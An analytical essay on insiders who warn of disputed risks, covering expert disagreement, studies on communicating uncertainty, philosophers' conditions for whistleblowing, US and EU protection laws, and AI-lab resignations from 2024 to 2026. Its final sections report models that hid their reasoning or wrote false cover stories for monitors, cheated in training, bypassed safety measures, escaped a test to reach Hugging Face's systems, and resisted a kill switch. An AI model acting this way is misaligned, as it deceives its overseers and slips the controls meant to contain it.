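Training and presentation seem to matter. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than ordinary citizens and were less inclined to expect zero risk. In later experiments, Viscusi (2002) found that award sizes varied with how the company's analysis was presented at trial. All of these findings come from answers to written scenarios, whereas a real jury hears both sides and then deliberates.

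If companies learn that an honest analysis will hurt them in court, some will stop writing such analyses. The NRC kept the Reed Report private for a similar reason. The premise that a company's own words count against it may be true, but acting on it could leave insiders with no estimates to expose because nobody dared to make them.

### When experts disagree

Another expert can counter a risk estimate with a different one. Suppose the researcher who resigned has an equally qualified colleague who stays and says the danger is low. If the listener thinks the colleague is 1.5 times as likely to say this when the danger is low as when it is high, the statement cancels the effect of the resignation, and the listener's probability of high danger falls from 27% back to 20%. A company's denial weakens the evidence from an authentic memo much less, because the company would probably deny hiding something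 whether or not it had.

People may also draw conclusions about experts in general from a dispute. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues, in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (2017), found that members of the public attributed disputes between experts to bias and incompetence as well as to the complexity of the world. Listeners who blame bias or incompetence have a reason to ignore both sides, which generally suits whoever wants to carry on as before.

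But opposing experts cancel out only if listeners consider them equally trustworthy. If the colleague who stayed would have said the danger was low in any case, because her job depended on it, her statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind. A departing employee with no pay at stake can therefore be more credible, even without a document. Martin also argues that a few dissenting experts can undercut a dominant position without winning the argument, because the position rests partly on appearing unanimous. The same tactic can help the side that is wrong, as it did when the tobacco companies presented the cause of lung cancer as an open question.

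An honest risk estimate also comes with uncertainty, and many scientists fear that admitting it will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

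In the first experiment, participants read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop for the range could easily have been chance, but the drop for the sentence was too large for that.

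Across the four experiments, giving the uncertainty as a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while describing it in words lowered trust by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. The pattern held for immigration statistics, even though immigration divides the British public, and people's prior opinions about immigration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty. On the BBC website, adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to an unemployment rate of 3.9% did not reduce trust in the figure or the statisticians.

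In a survey experiment about COVID-19 with 10,519 people, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a range with a number may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Earlier results were more mixed. In studies covered by the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

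These experiments suggest that an insider who disputes a risk should say "about one in 1,000, and between one in 500 and one in 5,000" rather than "about one in 1,000, but it could be higher or lower". The lesson may not transfer fully, because the experiments dealt with facts about the past and present, and an insider's warning is usually a forecast. Some of the ranges were also narrow. In the first experiment, the unemployment range extended about 5% on either side of the estimate. The third experiment included a much wider range, from 17,000 to 215,000 around a fall in unemployment of 116,000, which significantly lowered trust in the figure only when participants saw it without the central estimate. Estimates of rare disasters can be even less precise. If Rasmussen's figure could have been wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the top of the range would be a hundred times the bottom,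 and a reader might decide that the experts do not know the risk.

Van der Bles and colleagues note that people generally dislike uncertainty when they make decisions about the future. Someone who learns that nobody knows the odds of a disaster may prefer to avoid the product. An insider can therefore sometimes win more support by showing that the company's estimate is unreliable than by defending a different estimate.

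### A danger with nothing yet to show

An insider with a hidden document has evidence to show from the start. The document has a date, an author and a list of recipients, and a newspaper can print it. By contrast, before the Three Mile Island accident on 28 March 1979, critics of nuclear power could list cracked pipes and vulnerable cables but could not point to a core melt at a commercial American reactor. An insider who says a disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening next year will probably look wrong when the year ends without one, even if the estimate was correct.

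Yet people do mobilise against dangers they have never seen. *Advice and Dissent*, a book about American scientists who challenged government policy, examines campaigns against antiballistic missiles, supersonic airliners and pesticides. The critics opposed programmes worth billions of dollars and needed broad public support. The book's conditions for success include good timing, a suitable forum, credible scientists, and a danger that middle- or upper-class people could see as an obvious threat to themselves, but it does not list a secret among them. In 1971 Congress stopped funding the supersonic airliner, largely because of objections to its noise, cost and possible effects on the atmosphere, all of which people could debate in public.

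The General Electric engineers also won attention without revealing a hidden document, and testified to Congress 16 days after resigning. Their story of three people giving up good careers to oppose their own industry was easy to follow. AI researchers can attract coverage in the same way, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. Giving up a job is good evidence that a person is sincere but weaker evidence that they are right, because sincere people who overestimate a risk also resign.

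The engineers got newspaper coverage, but Californians voted down the nuclear referendum that June by about two to one. Coverage measures how many people heard a warning, not how many believed it. The defeat does not show that a hidden document would have changed the result, since the industry spent heavily against the measure and the state legislature had just passed milder restrictions.

A hidden fact can also persuade people more than it should. Suppose emails prove that the battery company hid a two-week delay in a safety test, and that the battery then passed. The insider's proof makes the company look dishonest, but the odds of a fire are unchanged. The engineer who puts those odds at one in a thousand has no emails to show and persuades hardly anyone. If the engineer has even a 27% chance of being right, the possibility of a hundred fires a year among 100,000 homes deserves far more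 attention than the delay.

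## Which grounds ethics and the law accept

An insider who fails to persuade the public may still have been right to speak, and the law may still forbid the company from punishing them. Philosophers and legislators have set conditions for when a warning is justified and when it is legally protected, mostly with hidden wrongdoing in mind. An employee who only disputes a risk easily meets some of these conditions but has difficulty meeting others.

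### De George's impartial observer

The philosopher Richard De George set out the best-known conditions in his textbook *Business Ethics* (1982). He held that an employee may go public if three things are true:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to a superior.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has tried the remaining channels inside the company.

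Going public becomes a duty only if two more things are true:

4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the employee is right and the danger is serious and likely.
5. The employee has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

The battery engineer expects a hundred fires a year, which is serious harm, while the company expects one in ten years. Whether the engineer meets De George's first condition therefore depends on whose estimate is right. But De George does not require documents at this stage, so an engineer who is right about the risk and has tried the internal channels may speak out based on judgment alone.

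The fourth condition is much harder for the engineer to meet. The company's fire-free trial somewhat supports its own figure, so an impartial observer who saw the trial results would probably not side with the engineer. The colleague who holds the denied test results can meet the condition by handing them over. So for De George, exposing a hidden fact is sometimes a duty, but disputing a risk is usually only permissible.

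De George had applied similar reasoning to the Ford Pinto in a 1981 article. He argued that Ford's engineers had to report their safety concerns to management, but had no duty to insist that management adopt their standards. In his view, engineers had no special expertise in how much to spend on safety. This argument is reasonable when the dispute is about which risks are acceptable, but it is weaker when the dispute is about probability, because an engineer may know much more than a manager about how often a part fails.

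### Bok on dissent and accusation

In her 1980 essay "Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility", Sissela Bok, another philosopher, wrote that a whistleblower dissents from the organisation's view, breaches loyalty to colleagues, and accuses someone of being responsible for a danger or an abuse. Each act brings its own obligation. The whistleblower has to get the facts right when dissenting, should try to fix the problem from inside before breaching loyalty, and must be fair to the accused.

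The battery engineer clearly dissents and breaches loyalty, but may have nobody to accuse. If the managers took their figure from a reasonable model and believed it, they made an honest mistake at worst. The engineer could accuse them of negligence for refusing to test more batteries, but would need evidence of the refusal.

Bok also required the danger to be concrete and close at hand, which excludes vague foreboding and prophecies about the distant future. House fires caused by a battery already on sale meet this requirement. The General Electric engineers' warning is a borderline case. They gave a concrete list of cracked parts, but their conclusion that an accident was certain to happen, at an unknown time and place, was close to prophecy.

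### Davis and complicity

Michael Davis argued in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996) that De George's theory fits the famous cases badly. Roger Boisjoly, for example, told investigators about the Challenger teleconference after the shuttle and its crew were lost, so he could not have been preventing that harm. Davis thought Boisjoly's duty came from his own part in what had happened.

On Davis's account, people must reveal what they know if they learned it through voluntary work for an organisation and they believe that the organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak out. Both beliefs must be justified and true. The battery engineer could have a duty to speak based only on a well-reasoned estimate, because Davis does not require documents that would convince anyone else. The duty would be clearest if the engineer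 had helped to design the battery.

However, the duty is difficult to apply to a disputed risk. Selling a battery with a one-in-a-thousand chance of fire may be a serious wrong, but selling one with a one-in-a-million chance probably isn't, so the engineer can't be sure the duty applies until someone establishes the odds. And if the engineer's evidence is already public, there is little left to reveal except an opinion.

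### Experts whom the narrow definition leaves out

De George, Bok and Davis ask when an employee should speak, while Brian Martin's objection concerns what happens to experts afterwards. He argues that the narrow definition of whistleblowing covers only dissenters who are correct, fully ethical and motivated solely by the public interest. He would look instead for suppression, in which supporters of a powerful group try to stop speech that threatens it or attack the speaker. The speaker need not be right or have exposed any wrongdoing.

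Melvin Reuber, the pathologist who re-read the government's cancer slides, resigned within days after a trade newsletter published his director's reprimand of him in April 1981. A jury later awarded him $875,000 for libel, but he lost on appeal and never again found a job that matched his qualifications. Cate Jenkins's agency transferred her for charging that industry studies had "consciously" minimised the hazard of dioxin, but she won her position back under whistleblower law. The two cases differ in too many ways to show that her accusation of intent explains why she fared better, but it brought her closer to the kind of claim such laws usually protect.

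One objection to Martin's definition is that it is wide enough to protect any disagreement. A company employs experts for their judgment, and a manager who thinks an engineer's estimate is a thousand times too high may honestly conclude that the engineer is bad at the job. If the manager could never act on that conclusion, a poor engineer could keep the job by predicting disaster. Martin concedes that poor performance may explain some of the dismissals he describes.

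The law could meet part of this reply by protecting experts for giving a warning, but not for doing poor work. An employer could still dismiss an engineer for careless arithmetic, but not for sending a careful estimate to a regulator. Courts would then have to work out why the employer acted, which is difficult when the warning is also a sample of the engineer's work. Martin expects little from legislation and thinks support organisations, sympathetic media coverage and alternative jobs would help dissenting experts far more.

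### "Substantial and specific danger" in US federal law

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most civilian employees of the US government from retaliation if they disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The last ground matters most for a disputed risk, because a danger can exist without anyone having broken a rule.

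The law does not protect ordinary disagreement over policy. A 2012 amendment protects a complaint about a lawful policy decision only if the employee reasonably believes the complaint reveals one of the listed problems. An official who merely thinks a safety budget is too small has a policy disagreement, but one who reasonably believes the same budget has created a substantial and specific danger has a protected disclosure.

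Courts judge the employee's belief by asking whether a disinterested observer, with the facts the employee knew or could easily have found out, could reasonably conclude the same. The test comes from *Lachance v. White* (1999). John White, a civilian employee of the Air Force, had criticised a programme that set standards for college courses on its bases. The appeals court ruled that his own belief in gross mismanagement was not enough, even if colleagues shared it. Congress wrote the test into the statute in 2012.

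The *Lachance* test is easier to meet than De George's, which requires the observer to be convinced that the employee is right. A judge applying *Lachance* need only find that a reasonable person could agree with the employee, so two engineers with opposite estimates of a risk could both pass. White lost in 2004, when the court held that a policy is gross mismanagement only if its error is "not debatable" among reasonable people. Almost no claim based on a judgment of risk could meet that standard, but in 2008 the court declined to apply it to warnings of danger.

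The 2008 case concerned Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police. She had told the Washington Post that staff shortages were endangering the public, and that a busy parkway often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. To decide whether a danger is substantial and specific, the court in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* considered three factors:

- **Likelihood.** A harm that could arise only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify.
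- **Timing.** A harm expected soon is more specific than one expected in the distant future.
- **Nature.** The court considers how bad the consequences would be.

Chambers eventually won and returned to her post in 2011. She had pointed to a particular road, a recommended number of officers and a danger that already existed. She had no secret document, and anyone could have counted the patrol cars.

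### A channel for professional disagreement

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing professional opinions sends an employee's objection to independent experts for examination, which protection from dismissal alone does not require.

Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on the California coast, used the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing professional opinions in 2013. He argued that newly studied faults nearby could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and he wanted it shut down until its owner showed that the safety equipment would survive. A panel reviewed his argument and disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. He received a reasoned answer, but it came from the agency whose position he was disputing.

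The procedure suits a disputed risk because the reviewers judge the analysis rather than anyone's honesty, and because their written reply leaves a record that others can check if an accident follows. Only the regulator's own staff and contractors can use it. A company would need independent reviewers to make a similar procedure credible.

### The rules for AI employees in late 2026

Most people who train AI models work for private companies, so the Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover them. Thirteen current and former employees complained in a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*. Forty-four US states let employees sue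 over a dismissal that violates public policy, but courts have required employees to name a specific statute that the employer broke. Federal securities law protects people who report that a company misled its investors, and a broken safety promise could count as misleading them. As Wilson and colleagues point out, a company that made no promises could take large risks without giving its staff anything to report under that law.

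California was the first state to write whistleblower protections specifically for the AI industry. Its law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train the largest models. According to FindLaw, the law defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many of the engineers who build the models. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies.

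A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the state's rules on frontier AI. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

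SB 53 also separates disputed risks from deception. It forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that published a risk of 1% while relying on a staff estimate of 10% could be breaking the law, and a covered employee could report it. Publishing the 1% figure would be legal if the company reasonably believed it.

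Large companies must also run an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors and officers, according to the text at FindLaw. This channel is the closest thing AI employees have to the nuclear regulator's procedure, but the law does not require independent experts or a reasoned decision. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule especially helps experts, because their employers can easily describe a disagreement as poor work.

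The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover far more people. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. Grassley tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). A Senate vote to begin debating the defence bill failed 50 to 46 in July (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*), and Congress had still not settled the bill in mid-November (Defense Daily, *Kaine*).

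To be protected under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employee who discloses a "substantial and specific" danger must reasonably believe that there has been a "failure to appropriately respond" to it. This is slightly narrower than the description by Sayidali and colleagues, who praise the federal bill for protecting employees who disclose such a danger even if no law has been broken. Because the employee has to fault someone's conduct, the claim is closer to what Bok called an accusation.

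A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and from August 2026 the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself. The directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What they must reasonably believe | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | The company poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or has broken the state's frontier AI rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, and covered colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
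| Federal bill, not yet law | Current and former employees and contractors | Someone has broken federal law, left AI technology open to theft, or failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people in the company with authority to act |
| EU directive and AI Act, in force | Workers, contractors, former workers and job applicants | The information is true and concerns a breach of the EU laws covered | The company and public authorities, and the public in limited cases |

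### An employee who puts catastrophe at 10%

Suppose an engineer in California believes there is a 10% chance that one of her company's models will escape human control and kill thousands of people within ten years. The company has read her analysis, disagrees with it, and has published its own estimate of 1%. It has broken no law and hidden no document.

If her job includes managing such risks, SB 53 may well protect a report to the state attorney general. A model that evades control and kills thousands is one of the catastrophes the law describes. She might not need to prove that her estimate of the odds is right, because even a 1% chance of thousands of deaths could be a "foreseeable and material" risk. But the law sets no numerical threshold for "material", and she would still have to show that the danger was specific. A forecast about an unnamed future model is less specific than a test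 in which a current model got around its controls. It is also unclear whether her own estimate counts as "information" that discloses a danger.

A colleague who trains the models and shares her view has no such protection. California's general whistleblower law covers him if he reports a violation, but he has no violation to report. SB 53 also would not cover the engineer if she feared that people would gradually lose control to AI over decades, because that would not be a single incident.

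The federal bill would cover both employees, so the dispute would be over whether the company responded "appropriately". The company could argue that it responded by reading her analysis and rejecting it. She could reply that no company should carry on at a 10% risk, or even at 1%. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable employee could think the response inadequate, which depends partly on what risk is acceptable. Judges might borrow the *Chambers* factors, because the bill uses the same phrase about danger. The potential harm is extreme, but its timing counts against her, since a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. The court in *Chambers* did not explain how to weigh a small annual chance against thousands of deaths, and a judge could dismiss the scenario as speculative.

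Sayidali and colleagues give an easier case for the federal bill. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this could have named the test and its weakness, and the harm was imminent. But the warning might fall outside SB 53 unless the employee could also point to a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

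If the engineer worked in the EU, her estimate alone would not be enough, because her report must concern a breach of the law. She might argue that the company's mitigation is so poor that it breaches the AI Act, which requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. No court has decided how far a company may differ from its own experts before it breaches that requirement. If she worked in New York, she would have a simpler route. The state's general labour law protects private employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it is not limited to risk staff or to catastrophes. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's note to companies, lists it among the laws that people dismissed after raising AI concerns might use.

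She would have much less protection if she gave her warning to a newspaper. Chambers could speak to a reporter because federal employees are also protected when they talk to the press. SB 53 and the federal bill cover only warnings to officials and people inside the company. The EU directive protects public disclosure if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the employee reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, but it still requires a breach. The usual reason for keeping reports private, protecting trade secrets, is weak here because she can explain why she believes there is a 10% risk without revealing how the company trains its models. Wilson and colleagues also note that a finding of substantial risk is not necessarily a trade secret.

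A judge may soon consider some of these questions. *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* (Berg, 2026) reports that a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in a California state court on 9 June 2026, claiming that xAI fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot. Congress could change the rules first. A House bill would replace state safety laws for frontier AI, including California's, with federal ones, and its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

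## AI departures that dispute the danger

Anyone applying these laws to a warning must first work out what the employee is claiming. Between 2024 and 2026, a series of researchers publicly left OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of its rival Claude. Most said their employer was taking too little care over a danger it openly acknowledged, and few alleged that it had hidden a particular fact.

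### Two resignations at OpenAI

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had led its "superalignment" team, which was supposed to find ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2024). Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

Leike was mainly disputing priorities. How much safety work is enough depends on how dangerous future systems will be and how much danger is acceptable, and OpenAI's files could not answer either question. But they could show whether safety work was getting a smaller share of the company's staff and computing power. Journalists later reported that OpenAI never gave Leike's team the 20% of its computing power that it had promised. A broken promise like that supports his complaint, though it does not show how likely a disaster is.

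OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike the next day. In their reply, reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Major controversy erupts at OpenAI* (2024), they wrote that the company needed "rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step, world-class security", and that there was no proven method for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a person can. Leike had complained about the company's past conduct, but their reply was mostly about their plans.

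Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked in its governance division until he quit in April 2024. He told the New York Times that the company's people were "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. OpenAI's plans and schedules could help confirm that it was racing, but "recklessly" adds a judgment that the danger was too great for that speed. Kokotajlo also refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company, and so risked losing nearly $2 million in shares, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. His willingness to risk that much suggests that he believed his warning.

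### The letter and its missing details

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The signatories listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction, and noted that AI companies had acknowledged these risks. But they wrote that the companies also held "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how likely various harms were.

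The signatories said that companies held important information and could not all be relied on to share it. This comes close to a claim of concealment, but they did not name a test result or risk estimate that any company had suppressed. They mostly wanted a way for such information to get out. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it before going public.

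The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity". An employee might see a company preparing to release a dangerous model but find that it was breaking no law. According to Whistleblower Network News, the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn disputed part of this argument, pointing to state law. SB 53 has since narrowed the gap in California, as Transparency International U.S. (2025) stressed in a coalition letter defending state AI laws.

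The gap is harder to close for someone whose only evidence is a forecast, like the engineer who put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) support the proposed federal bill but think it would probably not protect reports of "highly speculative future harms".

Casey Newton, the journalist who writes Platformer, thought the letter offered too few specifics and wrote that anyone looking for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times concerned a Microsoft test of its Bing search engine, which Microsoft denied at the time. Newton also complained that the signatories did not connect their fears to their companies' products and decisions, and said little about what safe development would look like.

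Newton himself replied that the signatories' agreements with their employers forbade them to say more. OpenAI had said it was removing some of the harsher terms, but a researcher who might still be sued has good reason to be vague. This is a fair answer to the complaint about missing allegations, but a weaker one to the complaint about missing proposals, because a researcher can describe how a careful company would test a model without revealing how OpenAI tests its own.

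Confidentiality also makes the letter hard to evaluate. A reader cannot tell whether an employee knows something terrible and may not reveal it, or has nothing to reveal. The signatories' proposal for an independent body was a sensible answer, since its experts could have examined the evidence without publishing it.

### Three complaints about how companies behave

Mrinank Sharma led safeguards research at Anthropic until February 2026. In his resignation letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" and said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He gave no specific reason for leaving. Tech Brew (2026) reported that his concerns went beyond AI and that he planned to study poetry. Newspapers often list him beside people who accused their companies of endangering others, but his letter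 is barely an insider warning because it made no definite charge of that kind against Anthropic.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned the same week over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times article she compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's. She wrote that people had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor", and she feared what advertising would lead the company to do with it. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and to keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. Hitzig predicted that the company would abandon those promises once it depended on the revenue, though she did not accuse it of lying.

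Her warning is therefore a prediction about how OpenAI will behave, and it doesn't depend on secret documents. Anyone can read the company's promises and check in a few years whether it has kept them, though outsiders may struggle to tell whether an advertiser has influenced an answer.

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and published his reasons in The Atlantic in October 2026. He had helped write the company's preparedness framework (its rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and overseen safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He objected to "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems appear.

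Robinson's evidence was largely public. He cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he also cited a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one human error could not cause a disaster. Robert Pollard complained that the single cable tunnel at Indian Point 2 lacked this kind of protection.

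An outside auditor could check part of Robinson's complaint by counting how many safeguards have to fail before an agent reaches the open internet and finding out whether one mistake could disable them all. Whether those safeguards are enough is a judgment, and Robinson based his on the view that an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single meltdown. OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". That may be true, but a company that pauses after every failure may still be relying on failures to show where its safeguards are weak.

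### What Coxon said about other people's beliefs

Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, where he resigned after four months. On 8 September 2026 he posted seven messages on X, accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and the fear is that AI systems will reach it by designing their own successors. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) wrote that the thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation.

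He had no hidden misconduct to report. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners. He also told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety efforts were sincere, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr (*Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). So confidentiality does not explain why he gave so few examples of wrongdoing there.

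In his most famous line, he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. On its face, this is a factual claim about what some people think, and whether it is true doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is.

Two Anthropic researchers quickly supported the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said he was posting in a personal capacity and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

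Financial Express later mistakenly attributed the 10% figure to Anthropic. Hubinger's post gives one senior researcher's view and, like one engineer's figure in a memo, is not evidence of what the company believed. Hubinger was also more specific than many retellings of his post. He thought the risk from present models was low and feared superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, as NDTV reported.

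Coxon did make one claim about something hidden. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If an executive told reporters the risk was 5% and told colleagues it was 40%, the public would have good reason to feel misled. Coxon named no executive and gave no figures, so nobody can yet compare the public statements with the private ones. Marks's remark about senior staff makes their fear more plausible, but it does not show that they hide it.

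The main dispute is over what to do about the danger. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must build superintelligence first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The case for continuing to compete depends on a forecast of what would happen if the company stopped, so paddo was only partly right to conclude that the disagreement was never about the facts.

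Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 12% if Anthropic stays in the race and 15% if it leaves the work to less careful rivals. On those figures, it should stay. But suppose it could instead stop and press for a global agreement to slow down, which would cut the chance to 3% if it succeeded and leave it at 15% if it failed. Stopping would be better if the agreement had more than a one in four chance of success. Coxon and Amodei could disagree only about the agreement's chance of success and still reach opposite conclusions. The choice is less stark in practice, since a company can ask for an agreement while it keeps building, as Amodei has done.

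Coxon thought that American companies could agree to pace their work, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. Fortune (2026) complained that his post left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. The complaint resembles Newton's, but Coxon's thread contained a proposal, even if most readers could do little to bring it about. Coxon also objected to a private company making the decision, calling the race a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat). That objection could not be settled by estimating the risk.

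### Staff accounts of unreleased models

Most of the people behind the most detailed warning of 2026 stayed anonymous. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates.

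Some of the behaviour they described occurred in tests. Developers often have a model write out its reasoning step by step so that people or other programs can check it for signs of rule-breaking. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a false "cover story" for whoever was monitoring them. Models also learned to cheat when it raised their scores in training, and some bypassed safety measures to do so.

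The companies could check these reports against their own records by comparing what a model wrote with what it did, but readers cannot. Readers also cannot tell how many of the two dozen sources saw the tests and how many only heard about them. Worried employees may also be more willing than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter.

Mills's sources also made judgments that test records could not settle. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of what release would mean feared that executives would choose profits over safety. People with access to much of the same information still disagreed, as had the specialists who read Melvin Reuber's slides.

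An insider could still accuse a company of concealment for withholding test results about an unreleased model. Mills reported that unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so outsiders have a reason to want test results even for models they cannot buy. The insider would have to show which results the company had withheld and what it had told the people at risk.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In Mills's report, neither company addressed the claim about cover stories.

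| Warning | Central claim | Type of dispute | Evidence offered | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI put products ahead of safety | Risk judgment, mainly about priorities | His experience leading a safety team | Promised rigorous testing and careful consideration |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | OpenAI was racing recklessly towards AGI | Risk judgment, about acceptable danger | His work there, with few specifics | Said it was proud of its safety record |
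| "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024 | Companies hold information about risks that staff cannot share | Mixed, but with no particular hidden fact | Confidentiality agreements, with no test results | OpenAI welcomed debate and created an anonymous hotline |
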